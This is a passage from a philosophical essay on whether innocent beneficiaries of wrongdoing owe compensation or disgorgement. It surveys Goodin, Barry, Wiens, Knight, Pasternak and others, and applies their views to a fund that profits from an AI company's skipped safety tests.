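You also presumably worked for some of what you have. Your salary may be due partly to Harvard and partly to your long hours at the office, and people normally deserve to keep what their own efforts produced. Goodin and Barry concede that you may sometimes keep both if you couldn't give up one without losing the other. They compare this with buying a stolen car in good faith. By the time you learn that it was stolen, you may have arranged your life around the car, and losing it might leave you worse off than if you had never had it. The law sometimes makes a similar allowance through the defence of change of position.

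Money is usually easier to give up than a car you depend on, and no one would have to give up a diploma. If paying would disrupt your life so badly that you would lose more than you gained from the wrongdoing, Goodin and Barry would consider reducing the amount. They treat such problems as pleas in mitigation, which can reduce or occasionally cancel what you must pay but leave the presumption in favour of paying in place. They deliberately don't say how often these pleas succeed, so in practice their view could require a great deal of beneficiaries or rather little.

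### If you only suspect a bribe

Suppose instead that your father's letters hint at a bribe, but you find no cheque and nothing conclusive. You think there is a 30% chance that he paid one, and your Harvard education was worth $100,000 to you. Goodin and Barry suggest that you could give up a share of the gain equal to that probability:

0.30 × $100,000 = $30,000

They offer this as one defensible answer among several. In a note, they add that if you believe in erring on the side of justice when in doubt, you have a reason to give up the whole $100,000.

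To compare the two, imagine 100 people in your position. If the 30% estimate is accurate, 30 of them hold wrongful gains, worth $3 million in total. Under the weighted rule, all 100 people pay $30,000 each, which also comes to $3 million. The total is right, but the 70 who got in honestly each pay $30,000 that they don't owe, and the 30 whose parents paid bribes each keep $70,000 that they should have given up. If everyone errs on the side of justice, all the wrongful gains are given up, but the 70 lose $7 million that was rightfully theirs. Without a limit, that policy would also make you give up everything over a 1% suspicion. It is reasonable only if keeping a wrongful gain is much worse than losing an honest one, which the 70 might fairly dispute.

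Goodin and Barry also think you should take all reasonable measures to find out whether your gains came from a wrong and, if so, who suffered. Without this duty, you could keep the probability low by never opening the letters. Once you know about the bribe, you should give up the gain as soon as you practically can. If you keep it when you know, or even have solid grounds to suspect, that it came from a wrong, you are doing wrong yourself.

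The fund could use the same arithmetic and give up $9 million if its managers thought there was a 30% chance that its extra $30 million came from a wrong. But Goodin and Barry are discussing uncertainty about what happened. You are sure that bribery is wrong and unsure only whether your father paid a bribe. The fund's managers might know exactly which tests the company skipped and still be unsure whether it had a duty to run them. More investigation might not settle that, and it is less obvious that they should treat doubts about right and wrong the same way as doubts about what happened.

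### When the gain doesn't cover the loss

In another version of the story, you struggled at Harvard, were too timid to take advantage of what it offered, and ended up only slightly better off for having gone. You find the man on the waiting list and give him the full value of your gain, but he lost far more than that.

Goodin and Barry think you have then done your duty. The wrongdoer should pay first, then anyone who helped, but in this story none of them is available. That leaves two innocent people and a large loss that neither deserves to bear. Goodin and Barry allow that the victim should perhaps bear some of it if he could easily have applied to Swarthmore, another good college, and done nearly as well.

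Your father committed the wrong for your sake, but Goodin and Barry think this neither strengthens your duty to give up the gain nor obliges you to pay anything beyond it. They compare his case with a bribe from someone who has a grudge against another candidate and wants only to keep that candidate out. You get the place because you happen to be next on the list. They think you would owe the same in both cases, since your father's guilty intentions don't become yours when you receive the benefit. In a note, they allow that the intention might make some difference, but not that it could explain the whole duty.

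Goodin and Barry limit the duty to the gain because they think the victim has an enforceable claim to the gains in your hands and no comparable claim against other people. Once you have handed over those gains, he has no more claim on you than on anyone else.

The public could cover the rest through fair taxes, which would take very little from each person. Goodin and Barry add that people who didn't know what would happen to them would sensibly agree to such a scheme, accepting a greater chance of a very small loss in return for protection against a very large one. They note that many countries compensate victims of crime out of public funds, but that, as far as they know, only New Zealand has a comparable scheme for accidents. They take this as a sign that most of us are more willing to leave people with their losses when nobody wronged them.

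This doesn't fit well with their argument for public compensation. Someone worried about a ruinous loss has as much reason to want protection against an accident as against a crime, so the argument supports New Zealand's scheme just as strongly. Public compensation would also be less attractive if the wrong harmed most of the public. If a careless AI company injured people all over a country, the taxpayers who covered the shortfall would include many of the victims.

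### Goodin on what we need to know

In *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, Goodin (2013) defends disgorgement as practical because it requires less information than other responses to a wrong. Goodin distinguishes these responses by whether they focus on people or objects, whether they focus on victims or perpetrators, and whether they depend on fault. Goodin accepts that making innocent beneficiaries give up their gains may not be the ideal response, but considers it at least feasible.

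This matters for old injustices. Suppose someone seized a family's farm 200 years ago. Nobody can punish the thief now. To return the farm, we would need to know who would have inherited it, and to compensate the descendants, we would need to know how their lives would have gone without the theft. Disgorgement instead requires us to find out who now holds wealth that came from the theft, and how much of it they hold.

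According to Duus-Otterström's *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017), Goodin thinks the money can then go back into society's general pool of resources. Nobody has to trace the descendants before the holder gives it up.

It can still be very difficult to work out which gains came from the wrong and how large they are. In the fund's case, this depends on what its stake would be worth if the company had been careful, which nobody can observe. Disgorgement removes the need to establish who was harmed and by how much, but someone must still estimate how the investor would have fared without the wrong.

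A remedy's feasibility also doesn't show that anyone owes it. Taking money from everyone whose surname begins with a particular letter would be even easier, but that doesn't mean they owe it. Goodin's argument helps us choose between remedies if we already have some reason to take the gain from the person who holds it.

### Why give up what nobody can claim?

In the case of the fire, the reason is that one of the 1,000 applicants has a claim on your gain, which the fire didn't cancel. Similarly, a wallet you find doesn't become yours just because you can't tell whose it is.

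Unlike the owner of the wallet, though, the man on the waiting list never owned your salary. Duus-Otterström uses an example from the philosophers Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland to suggest how he could still have a claim to some of it. Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, who was clearly the best candidate, and Sam gets the job instead. Sam's only other option would have paid 20% less. Adam doesn't own Sam's extra income, but Duus-Otterström thinks it belongs to Adam in a weaker moral sense, because he would have had it if Polly had not wronged him. Duus-Otterström calls giving it to Adam "weak restitution", to distinguish it from returning a car or a family heirloom to its owner.

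The word "belongs" seems to assume much of what a sceptic about Sam's duty would dispute. But if weak restitution makes sense at all, it explains why you can't keep the money after the fire. An unknown person has a better claim to it than you do. You should also keep looking for that person if there is any realistic chance of finding them.

Suppose you find the mechanic and he is too proud to take your money. According to Aarhus University's summary, Lippert-Rasmussen objects that victims would then have to accept it. This objection is awkward for anyone who thinks the gain has to reach the mechanic. Goodin and Barry seem to have an easier answer, since they can let him refuse and still tell you to give the money up, because neither his refusal nor the fire entitles you to keep it.

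The $900,000 surplus and the enlarged class are harder to explain. Goodin and Barry say that a wronged person has an enforceable claim to the beneficiary's gains, but no applicant has a remaining claim in either case. The man whom Harvard turned away has already received everything he lost, and in the enlarged class there was no such man. Harvard might have a claim because the bribes wronged it by corrupting its official, but that would make Harvard a victim, and Goodin and Barry want the duty to hold without one.

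Goodin and Barry's distinction between real and incidental benefits also becomes hard to apply. The fortune that began in the smoky bar was incidental because it included nothing taken from the victims, but the bribes that enlarged the class took nothing from any applicant either. Goodin and Barry could reply that the bribes bought the places, so the places were an essential part of the wrong regardless of who lost out. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the students must give up their gains.

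A student might instead get into an equally enlarged class because of a clerical error. Like each of those students, this one did nothing wrong and gained the same advantage. Goodin and Barry would make each of those students give up $100,000, but say they would not be remotely tempted to insist on it in the case of the clerical error. The cases differ only in what somebody else did, and no applicant lost a place in either.

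Goodin has described such gains as morally tainted. Lindstad doubts that this helps. If the taint stayed with the money, passing the money on would only spread the taint, and we ought to destroy the money instead. Lindstad thinks Goodin probably means, more modestly, that people have a weaker entitlement to gains that came from a wrong. But the critic was asking whether their entitlement is weaker, and why.

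Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, tries to explain what the taint is. Parr imagines an embezzler who moves money from a victim's bank account to that of someone who knows nothing about it. The recipient spends it on a circus ticket. Later the embezzler repents and compensates the victim in full. Nobody has a loss left to repair, but Parr thinks the recipient should still give up the gain.

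Parr supports this with two cases. In the first, one person was born with two eyes and another person has none. In the second, a child was born with one eye, the child's parents stole a second from an unknown victim, and another person has none. In each case, a cheap and painless operation could give the blind person one of the sighted person's eyes. Parr thinks we have more reason to operate in the second case. The two blind people are equally badly off, so the difference must have something to do with how the child got the second eye.

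Taking the eye away could deter other thieves, which partly explains the difference. But Parr believes the difference would remain even if the operation deterred nobody, because letting the child keep the eye allows the parents to complete an immoral plan. Parr thinks this is bad for the parents and also bad in itself. On this view, a gain is tainted only if the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it. Parr doesn't require anyone to give up a gain if doing so would simply waste it, such as when the only way to get rid of it is to burn it.

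This would preserve the duty in the enlarged class, but only by making intention matter, and Goodin and Barry deny that it does. You would have to give up your gain if your father paid the bribe for your sake. If a stranger paid it only to keep out an enemy's son, your place would be good luck, and Parr would treat it like any other luck.

Lindstad replies that wanting to give your child a second eye is a good intention. The immoral part of the parents' plan was stealing the eye, and moving the eye to a third person doesn't undo the theft. Lindstad also suspects that the intuition would mostly disappear if the child had grown up with both eyes and was as attached to them as anyone else is to theirs.

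The reply works well against the case of the eyes but less well against the bribe. The father may want the best for his child, but what he set out to do, getting the child into Harvard by paying an official, is itself corrupt. If the child gives up the gain, the father's plan has at least partly failed, though the child still had the education.

Deterrence may also give the state a good reason to take the money, even when nobody can claim it. But it gives you little reason to give up a gain that only you know about. If you burn your father's letters and never mention them, no other father will learn that bribery paid.

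*On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) instead argues that the beneficiary pays principle is defensible only as a principle of distributive justice, which concerns how people should share benefits and burdens, rather than as a principle for correcting wrongs. On that view, the student might have to pay because the bribe left them with more than their fair share. But the student who got in through a clerical error could have just as much, and it is hard to see why only one of them should pay.

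Goodin and Barry therefore have a good case for giving up gains when someone has a claim but can't be found, and a much weaker one when nobody has a claim at all. The fund's $30 million could fall under either case. If the company wronged people simply by exposing them to danger, it has a great many victims, whom nobody could list, and the fund is in much the same position as you were after the fire. If the company wrongs nobody until someone gets hurt, and nobody has been, the fund is more like a student in the enlarged class.

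## The view that benefiting is not itself the ground of the duty

Perhaps a victim's claim creates the duty, and the gain only shows who is in a position to meet it. Barry and Wiens defend a view of this kind in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. They agree that many innocent beneficiaries owe something to victims, but argue that they owe it only because keeping the gain helps sustain the wrong. Other philosophers think luck is what matters.

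### Two cars and a bomb

Barry and Wiens begin with two cases that most people judge differently. In Stolen Car, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who doesn't know it was stolen. Bill then disappears and leaves no assets. Susan must give John the car, or something of equal value if she no longer has it.

In Terrorist Bombing, a bomb badly injures several people. Bill runs into a café to get away from it and meets Susan, and the two of them later build a very profitable business. Nobody can find the bomber or any money the bomber left. Bill and Susan would never have met without the bomb, but Barry and Wiens find it far-fetched that this gives the pair a special duty to the injured. Bill and Susan may have a duty to help because they can easily afford it, but anyone else with that much money would have the same duty.

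People gain from a wrong in both cases but owe something in only one, so gain alone can't explain the duty. The obvious explanation is that in the first case Susan has John's property. Barry and Wiens attribute this view to Robert Fullinwider, who devised the driveway example, and to the philosopher Norbert Anwander. On this view, a beneficiary owes something only when the victim can ask for restitution.

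Restitution can cover more than the thing the thief took. In the Unwanted Car example, Bill steals John's car, decides he no longer needs his old one, and gives the old one to Susan. Susan never had John's car, but if Bill had sold it and given her the cash, John could have asked her for the cash. Lawyers use the term "tracing" for identifying one asset as a stand-in for another, and Barry and Wiens think John can trace his claim to Bill's old car in the same way.

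Suppose Bill owned $20,000 worth of property before he stole John's car, worth $10,000. He now has $30,000 worth, and John has a claim to $10,000 of it. If Bill gives Susan his own old car, worth $6,000, and John can't recover anything from Bill, John can claim $6,000 from Susan. If Bill instead uses $6,000 to repay a debt he already owed Susan, John can claim nothing from her, because she was entitled to that money anyway.

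Restitution doesn't explain the duty in No Promotion, the last of the four main cases. In this case, the senior members of a law firm create a working environment that makes it systematically harder for women to win promotion. Some men get senior jobs as a result, although they know nothing about the discrimination. Nobody can say which women a fair process would have promoted, so no particular woman has a claim to any particular man's job. Barry and Wiens still think the promoted men owe the women something beyond what anyone owes to victims of discrimination.

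### Two ways to sustain a wrong

In Stolen Car and No Promotion, the victims have claims that remain unmet while the beneficiaries keep what they gained. Barry and Wiens conclude that an innocent beneficiary has a special duty to the victim if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm. They count the violation of a right as wrongful harm even if it leaves the victim no worse off. A beneficiary can sustain such harm in either of two ways:

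1. The beneficiary receives a thing, or an amount of value, to which the victim has a claim, and that claim is still unresolved.
2. The beneficiary receives a benefit in violation of the victim's claims on a wrongful practice or institution, and those claims are still unresolved.

Susan sustains the wrong to John in the first way, whether she has his car or Bill's old one. The promoted men sustain the wrong to the women in the second way. The firm's practices gave the men an advantage that violated the women's claims to fair treatment, and they benefited materially from it.

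An advantage doesn't create an extra duty unless the person actually benefits from it. Suppose a university's admissions policy favours men, but it rejects a particular man anyway. He had a better chance than the women who applied, but Barry and Wiens think he owes them no more than any other man does. The men the university admits do owe something extra to the women it rejected.

A promoted man can't escape the duty by showing that he would have won the job in a fair contest. Barry and Wiens compare him with a firm that wins a government contract after somebody else pays a bribe. The firm might have won anyway, but it should at least be willing to bid again. Similarly, the promoted men might have to be evaluated again. This wouldn't always put things right. If their employer had paid for training courses only for men, they would probably win the second contest too, because the training had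 made them better qualified.

The duty can be demanding. If a man learns about the discrimination just as the firm offers him a senior job, Barry and Wiens think he should refuse it, even if he gets a reputation as a troublemaker and knows that another man will take the job instead. If he accepts, he must make greater sacrifices for the women than he would otherwise have had to. How much the duty can require depends on how serious the harm is.

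On Barry and Wiens's account, Susan and the promoted men owe something for the same basic reason as people who injure others. We all have a fairly strict duty not to contribute to wrongful harm, and sustaining such harm is a distinctive way of contributing to it. They accept that benefits can trigger duties but deny that benefit grounds them.

### Barry's two papers

Barry also co-wrote, with Goodin, the paper arguing that people must give up wrongful gains even when there is no victim to repay. The two papers agree about the bomb case, which is very close to Goodin and Barry's case of the plane and the smoky bar. They seem to disagree about what happens once somebody has compensated the victim.

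In Theft and Recovery, Bill sells John's car and gives the money to Susan, but John finds Bill and gets full compensation from him. Barry and Wiens say Susan owes John nothing, because his claim is settled. If the government had compensated John instead, she might owe the government, which would then bear the loss. In Court Order, the women at the law firm sue, win full compensation and force the firm to reform. The men still have jobs they got through discrimination, but their duty to the women has ended.

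Goodin and Barry, by contrast, would make all ten students in their bribery example give up everything they gained, although a tenth of the money would cover the only victim's loss.

The main claims of the two papers are logically consistent. Barry and Wiens ask only what beneficiaries owe to victims, and set aside whether people must give up gains for other reasons. Susan could therefore owe John nothing and still have a duty not to keep the money. But Barry and Wiens suggest in a footnote that Theft and Recovery counts against a general duty to give up innocently received benefits. Anyone who accepts that suggestion will find it hard to accept what Goodin and Barry say about the students.

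The footnote may infer too much from the case. Once Bill has compensated John for the car, Bill has in effect bought it, and the money he gave Susan has become an ordinary gift at his own expense. That could be why it seems harmless for her to keep it. The students' parents haven't compensated anyone for the places they bought, so a person could let Susan keep the money and still expect the students to give up their places.

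### Missing an interview

In *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice*, Haydar and Øverland (2014) argue that benefiting from a wrong creates a strong requirement to compensate the victim only if further conditions hold. They offer these conditions to explain why some people who gain from a wrong seem to owe more than people who gain from somebody's bad luck.

Haydar had proposed in a 2009 article that either of two conditions weakens the duty. The first is that the recipient could permissibly have accepted the benefit while knowing all the facts, and the second is that the wrongdoer was not acting to benefit someone else. The first condition gives the right answers about the cars and the bomb. Susan could not permissibly have accepted John's car if she had known that Bill stole it, but Bill could have gone into the café while knowing about the bomb. This condition is less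 helpful in disputed cases, because whether you may accept a gain may depend on whether you would owe it to the victim.

Barry and Wiens test the importance of intention with two cases from Haydar and Øverland. Wanda and Brent are the only candidates for a job. Hank steals Wanda's car, she misses her interview, and Brent gets the job. In one version, Hank knows nothing about the job. In the other, he steals the car to get the job for Brent, who doesn't know about the plan. Many people think Brent owes Wanda something only in the second version.

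If so, the criterion has a problem, because Brent's gain is the same in both versions and Wanda has no claim to the job itself, since nobody knows who would have won it. Barry and Wiens reply that Brent owes her something in both versions. People taking part in a fair hiring process have a claim that others not obstruct them, and Hank violated that claim whether he meant to or not. Brent should at least agree to another round of interviews.

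Barry and Wiens suspect that the second version seems worse because we imagine that Hank and Brent must be connected, or that Brent knew about the plan. In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match to help her rival Steffi Graf return to the top of the rankings. They think it implausible that his intention gave Graf a different kind of duty from other players who benefited from Seles's absence, although Graf's duty might have been different if the attacker had been her father.

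The example is a good one against intention, but what Barry and Wiens say about Brent makes their criterion harder to defend. They assume that the employer treated Wanda fairly and that the hiring practice violated none of her claims. Her claim is against Hank, an individual thief rather than an institution. If claims against individuals are enough for the second kind of sustaining, Barry and Wiens need to explain more carefully why the people injured by the bomb have no claim on the profits of the business.

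Suppose, too, that the employer refuses to reopen the job. Brent could resign, but Wanda would still have missed her only chance. He could partly compensate her with money, but so could anyone else who had enough. If withholding that money counts as sustaining the harm, then every bystander who could help and doesn't is sustaining it too. Brent has his salary because of the theft, but if that is why he should pay, his duty rests on his gain rather than on his sustaining the harm.

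### Whether it is only luck

*Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (Knight 2013) offers a simpler explanation of what innocent beneficiaries owe. Luck egalitarians think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of brute luck, meaning the results of risks they did not choose to take. In Butt's island example, neither B nor C chose to have the river diverted. B was lucky and C unlucky, so B should help C. A, by contrast, had earned the larger harvest.

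Knight points out that we can't tell from the usual examples whether injustice or luck creates the duty, because the beneficiary is lucky and the victim unlucky in all of them. Knight therefore adds other characters, including Bystander, who is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but because of natural talent rather than a wrong. If benefiting from injustice creates the duty, only the beneficiary has to compensate the victim and will then be worse off than Bystander, although neither did anything wrong. If luck creates it, the beneficiary and Bystander should share the cost.

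Unfortunate is as badly off as the victim, but because of a lack of natural talent. Suppose each has $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the injustice. Knight says the benefiting view would give the whole gain to the victim, leaving the victim with $20,000 and Unfortunate with $10,000. Luck egalitarianism would split the gain, so each would have $15,000. Knight finds it hard to justify leaving Unfortunate so much poorer than the victim just because nobody wronged Unfortunate.

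A defender of the benefiting view could answer that the beneficiary, unlike Bystander, isn't entitled to the gain. Knight thinks this assumes what the defender has to prove. Suppose a child gives a friend a toy by mistake, while another child has a toy that fell out of the sky. Why should the friend lose a toy when the two lucky children could share one? The law may require only the friend to give the toy back, but we would still need a moral reason for the law to treat them differently.

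Barry and Wiens make two replies to Knight. First, they argue that beneficiaries have directed duties, which are owed to particular people who are wronged if the duties aren't met. Luck egalitarianism can explain why Susan should share her good luck, but not why she must share it with John rather than with someone whose car was struck by lightning. Second, they argue that Knight's view can't distinguish beneficiaries who owe something from those who don't. The business partners who met because of the bomb also had good luck, so on Knight's view they too would have to pay.

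Neither reply is likely to convince someone who agrees with Knight about Unfortunate. Knight knows that the duties are supposed to be directed and is asking what could justify directing them. A luck egalitarian might also be willing to make the business partners share their luck with the injured and with other unlucky people. But Stolen Car is difficult for Knight, because if Susan gave the proceeds to a stranger in equal need, John would surely have a complaint of his own.

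Duus-Otterström defends the link between beneficiary and victim by appealing to corrective justice. On that view, a beneficiary may have an extra reason to help victims of the same injustice, and this reason could exist alongside concern about luck. For example, a person might owe John his car and separately owe the unlucky a share of whatever good luck remains.

### Asking people to divide the money

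Researchers later put Knight's case to Americans recruited through Amazon's online task site, Mechanical Turk, in four small experiments with about 50 people in each. In the first, people read that Walter had received $10,000 as the result of an injustice in which he had no part. John was the victim of that injustice, while Hugh had simply had very bad luck. Both earned just enough to meet their basic needs. Walter did not need the money to meet his own, and believed he should give some of it away. People used sliders to divide the $10,000 between the three men.

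The 47 people whose answers counted gave John an average of $4,591 and Hugh an average of $2,384. About 64% gave John more than Hugh, while 28% had Walter give money away without favouring John. The rest let Walter keep all the money.

In the second experiment, Hugh was the victim of a different injustice from the one that enriched Walter. On average, the 48 people whose answers counted gave John $4,902 and Hugh $2,299, and let Walter keep $2,748. 71% favoured John. If people had cared only about helping victims of injustice, they would have had no reason to treat John and Hugh differently.

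The other two experiments tested what happens after compensation. In these, Charles had fully compensated John, as well as the victim of another injustice and an unlucky man. Of these four people, John still received the highest average payment, at $3,155 in the third experiment and $3,038 in the fourth, in which the men also no longer minded what had happened to them.

| Experiment | People counted | Average to the victim | Average to the merely unlucky man | Share favouring the victim |
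|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | $4,591 | $2,384 | 64% |
| 2 | 48 | $4,902 | not included | 71% |
| 3, after compensation | 42 | $3,155 | $1,486 | 50% |
| 4, after compensation that left nobody minding | 47 | $3,038 | $1,174 | 32% |

Where nobody had compensated John, most people favoured him, which counts against Knight's suggestion that people intuitively favour an equal split. Once Charles had paid, people were much more divided. In the fourth experiment 51% did not favour John and 32% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. This gives some support to Barry and Wiens, who think a beneficiary's duty to a victim ends once the victim has been fully compensated. But the average payments to John suggest that many people disagree.

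The experiments also leave much of Knight's argument untested. Walter always got his money from an injustice, so participants never judged whether he would owe less if he had got it through luck alone. They also read that he already believed he should give some away, which makes the results better evidence about who should receive the money than about whether he owes any. The description didn't say how the injustice had produced the $10,000, so some participants may have assumed that the money had belonged to John, although only three of the 47 in the first experiment gave John all of it.

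### A victim who says no

Even if beneficiaries have directed duties to victims, philosophers still need to explain why. Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *The Benefits of Injustice and Its Correction*, argues that the four best explanations in the literature all fail because they also imply that victims must accept the money, which nobody believes.

Aarhus University's summary illustrates this with the idea that people who keep the proceeds of a wrong undermine their own condemnation of it. A victim who turns down the money also leaves the effects of the wrong in place, so if consistency requires the beneficiary to undo those effects, it seems to require the victim to help. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we must either give up the duty or find a new explanation for it. Beneficiaries might still have to pay for other reasons, such as usually being better off than the victims.

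The objection is very strong against views that treat a wrongful gain's continued existence as simply a bad thing that everyone has reason to end. It seems weaker against a view based on claims. If you borrow $50 from a friend, you must repay it, but your friend can tell you to forget about it. Similarly, Susan may have to offer John his car even though John may let her keep it.

Barry and Wiens could say that a victim who refuses has waived the claim, so the beneficiary no longer sustains the violation. They would then have to put less weight on the general duty not to contribute to wrongful harm and more on the victim's right to decide what happens to the claim. Susan's duty already seems to rest more on that right. It is harder to say what a woman at the law firm would be waiving, since she has no claim to any particular man's job and can't waive the other women's claims to fair treatment.

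### Replies from the climate debate

In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby answer another group of sceptics, who doubt that the principle can work for climate change. They treat the explanations of the duty given by Goodin, by Butt, and by Barry and Wiens as complementary, and try to show that the principle is still worth developing.

One objection is that nobody alive today has benefited from the Industrial Revolution. The political theorist Simon Caney says that you benefit from something if you are better off than you would otherwise have been. But without industrialisation, people would have met different partners and had different children. You wouldn't have been poorer in that world, because you wouldn't have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

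Barry and Kirby reply that the problem doesn't affect gains from policies adopted during a person's lifetime. Someone who paid less for energy last year because their government neglected the climate would still have existed if it had acted. For older emissions, they suggest there may be several ways to benefit.

Butt compares the actual world with one in which the same people treated one another justly and by consent, however unlikely it is that those people would have existed. This avoids the non-identity problem but creates another. Some white-owned businesses in South Africa had profited from apartheid but said that they would have done better without it. If they were right, Butt's comparison would imply that they had not benefited, although it seems fair to ask them to help the victims. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith instead compares how property is actually distributed with how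 it would be distributed if the world had gone as it should.

Barry and Kirby add a way of benefiting that doesn't require a comparison with how things would otherwise have gone. Suppose a couple conceives a child during an infection that gives the child a permanent, painful condition. If they had waited, they would have had a different child. Some philosophers say that the couple harms the child by causing it to be in pain, even though this child could not have had a better life. Barry and Kirby suggest that something can likewise benefit you by causing you to be in a good state. On this view, industrialisation has benefited people who enjoy its goods and services, even if they would never have existed without it.

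This makes beneficiaries much easier to find but doesn't show how much each of them gained. We normally calculate a gain by subtracting what people would otherwise have had from what they have. Without that comparison, we need another way to decide how much of a comfortable life they should pay for.

Other objections are easier to answer. One is that many people who profited from past emissions are dead, but Barry and Kirby ask the living to give up only gains that they themselves enjoy. Caney suggests that nobody may have a net gain once we include the cost of dealing with climate change. But the principle is supposed to leave people with no gain after they pay. And when it conflicts with the principle that polluters should pay, we could apply it to emissions from before anyone now living was born and make polluters pay for emissions since then.

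Knight worries that the principle could excuse rich countries that haven't benefited from injustice. Barry and Kirby answer that when one reason for a duty doesn't apply, others still can. They give the example of two towns on a river. If the upstream town can prove that its toxins didn't make people downstream ill, it doesn't owe them compensation for poisoning. But it might still have to help them because it is much richer.

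The earliest industrialists could not have known that their emissions would be dangerous. Barry and Kirby imagine two fishing villages that share a river and reasonably believe that it will never run out of fish. The upstream villagers catch and store so many fish in snow that the people downstream start to go hungry. The upstream villagers aren't to blame, but they should hand over some of the fish, and they have more reason to do so than equally well-fed strangers. Barry and Kirby think this would still be true if the upstream villagers had given the fish to another village. Their principle can therefore apply when nobody is to blame for the harm, which makes it much broader than a rule about the proceeds of deliberate crimes.

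### Whether holding AI shares sustains a wrong

None of these philosophers asks whether AI shareholders sustain a wrong. To find out, we have to ask what claims the company has violated and whether a shareholder helps to keep them unresolved.

Suppose the company trained its models on books without the permission it needed and should have paid for. The authors have a claim to money that the company kept. This is fairly close to Unwanted Car, and Barry and Wiens's first condition could apply if some of that money reached the shareholders, for instance as a dividend. But John can turn to Susan only if he can't recover his loss from Bill. Likewise, the authors should get the money from the company as long as it can pay and they can make it do so.

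By contrast, an investor who buys shares from another investor at the full market price has paid for what they received, so any gain they owe would have to come from what happens to the shares afterwards. Their position is like Susan's in another of Barry and Wiens's cases, where John needs a new car after the theft and buys one that Susan was already selling. Susan gains from the theft because it brings her a customer, but she owes John nothing because she keeps nothing he has a claim to.

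The fund's extra $30 million came from skipped precautions. Skipping them put people in danger but didn't take any of their property, so the second condition fits better. Perhaps those people have a claim to rules for AI companies that protect them from such dangers. If so, the fund is a little like the shoppers in Barry and Wiens's sweatshop case, who buy cheap clothes without knowing how badly the factories treat their workers. Barry and Wiens say that the shoppers benefit in violation of the workers' claims to fair labour institutions, and sustain that violation if they neither compensate the workers nor press for reform.

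The fund might therefore be able to meet its duty without handing over the whole $30 million, if it worked seriously for better rules. It might also have a duty before anyone is hurt if exposing people to the danger violates their rights, since Barry and Wiens count a violated right as wrongful harm even if the victim is no worse off.

However, keeping the gain does not seem to keep the danger going. When Susan keeps John's car, John can't have it. If the fund sold its shares, somebody else would own them and the company's models would be just as dangerous. Giving away the $30 million wouldn't make the company test its models either. A shareholder with enough votes might be able to force it to, and by not doing so would sustain the wrong in a way that an ordinary bystander doesn't. But most shareholders have few votes or none, and although they can press for reform, so can people who own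 no shares.

Barry and Wiens might compare the fund with the man who knows he was offered a promotion because of discrimination. He should refuse it whether or not this helps any of the women, even though another man will take it. That may be right, but it suggests that he should refuse in order to avoid taking part in the wrong, not because accepting would prolong it. For most AI shareholders, too, the objection to keeping the gain would have to be something other than its effect on the people in danger.

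If Barry and Wiens are right, the company could also end the fund's duty to the victims by fully compensating them and beginning to take the precautions it owed. As in Court Order, the fund would then owe them nothing more. It could keep whatever remained of the $30 million unless it had some other reason to give the money up, as Goodin and Barry think it would.

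## Investors who choose or intend to gain

Most cases in this debate involve involuntary benefits, because Butt and others set out to show that people can owe something for them. Nobody asked the farmer on Butt's island whether they wanted the extra water, and the owner of the new driveway was on holiday when the crew arrived. Investors are usually in a different position. They choose what to buy and can often sell it again, and some know a good deal about the companies they own.

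Suppose the fund's managers knew about the skipped precautions when they bought their stake from the earlier shareholder, and expected that skipping them would put the company ahead of more careful rivals. The extra gain is still $30 million, but it is harder to call the fund innocent.

### Choosing to benefit

In a 2014 paper, *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing*, the political philosopher Avia Pasternak argued that people who choose to benefit from a wrong can owe more than people who couldn't avoid benefiting. Pasternak accepts the beneficiary pays principle but adds a duty not to benefit from the wrong at all. Unterreiner uses an example in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* to show how this differs from a duty to compensate. A regime murders an entire ethnic group, melts their belongings into gold bars and gives the gold to another group. A duty not to benefit gives the recipients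 a reason to refuse the gold, but a duty to compensate doesn't, because nobody is left to compensate.

On Pasternak's account, people benefit voluntarily when they actively choose to and could have chosen not to. Those who benefit unwittingly or under duress are involuntary beneficiaries and need only give up what they gained.

Pasternak gives the example of a company that knowingly contracts with an overseas factory whose bosses violate the workers' rights. The contract lowers the company's costs and raises its profits. If the factory can't pay all the compensation, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay "more in compensation to the workers than it gained from the deal". Suppose the workers have lost $500,000, the factory can pay $100,000, and the company saved $150,000 by using it. A company that didn't know about the violations would owe up to $150,000, leaving the workers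 $250,000 short. A company that knew could owe some or all of that $250,000 as well.

Unterreiner describes the extra money as a penalty on top of compensation, so it might still be due even if the factory had already paid the workers in full. In Pasternak's example, though, the money is compensation, so presumably none is due once the workers have recovered what they lost.

Pasternak argues that the company owes more because accepting the benefit itself wrongs the workers. This helps explain why Butt's limit might not apply. Butt caps what beneficiaries owe at what they gained so that they don't become victims of the wrong themselves. That is a good reason to protect someone who had no say, but a much weaker reason to protect a company that could have used a different factory.

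But removing the limit doesn't explain why the company should pay for the rest of the loss. People who do wrong normally owe compensation for the harm their own wrong caused, and accepting a benefit may cause no further harm. Suppose the café has already closed for good when the baker learns that the story about the rats was a lie, and the baker puts out extra tables anyway. This may insult the café owner, but the restaurant owner caused the $50,000 loss. Pasternak's defender could reply that somebody has to bear whatever the restaurant owner can't pay, and that the baker has at least wronged the café owner, who has wronged nobody. That seems a fair reason to ask the baker for more than the $8,000 gain, though perhaps not for the whole $50,000.

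The company in the factory example also contributes to the wrong, because its payments to the factory help the bosses stay in business on the same terms. Someone who thinks only contribution matters could therefore agree with Pasternak about the company and still deny that the baker owes anything extra. The fund's managers are a better test, because their money went to the earlier shareholder and none of it went to the AI company. If Pasternak is right about them too, the fund could owe more than $30 million to people the company had harmed and couldn't compensate.

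### Intending a gain you can't refuse

People can also intend to profit from something they can't avoid. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue that some beneficiaries aren't innocent even though they didn't contribute to the wrong and couldn't have escaped the gain. Both sides in the debate usually presume that everyone in this position is innocent. Goodin and Pasternak disagree because some of these people intend to benefit in ways that make it wrong to form the intention and act on it.

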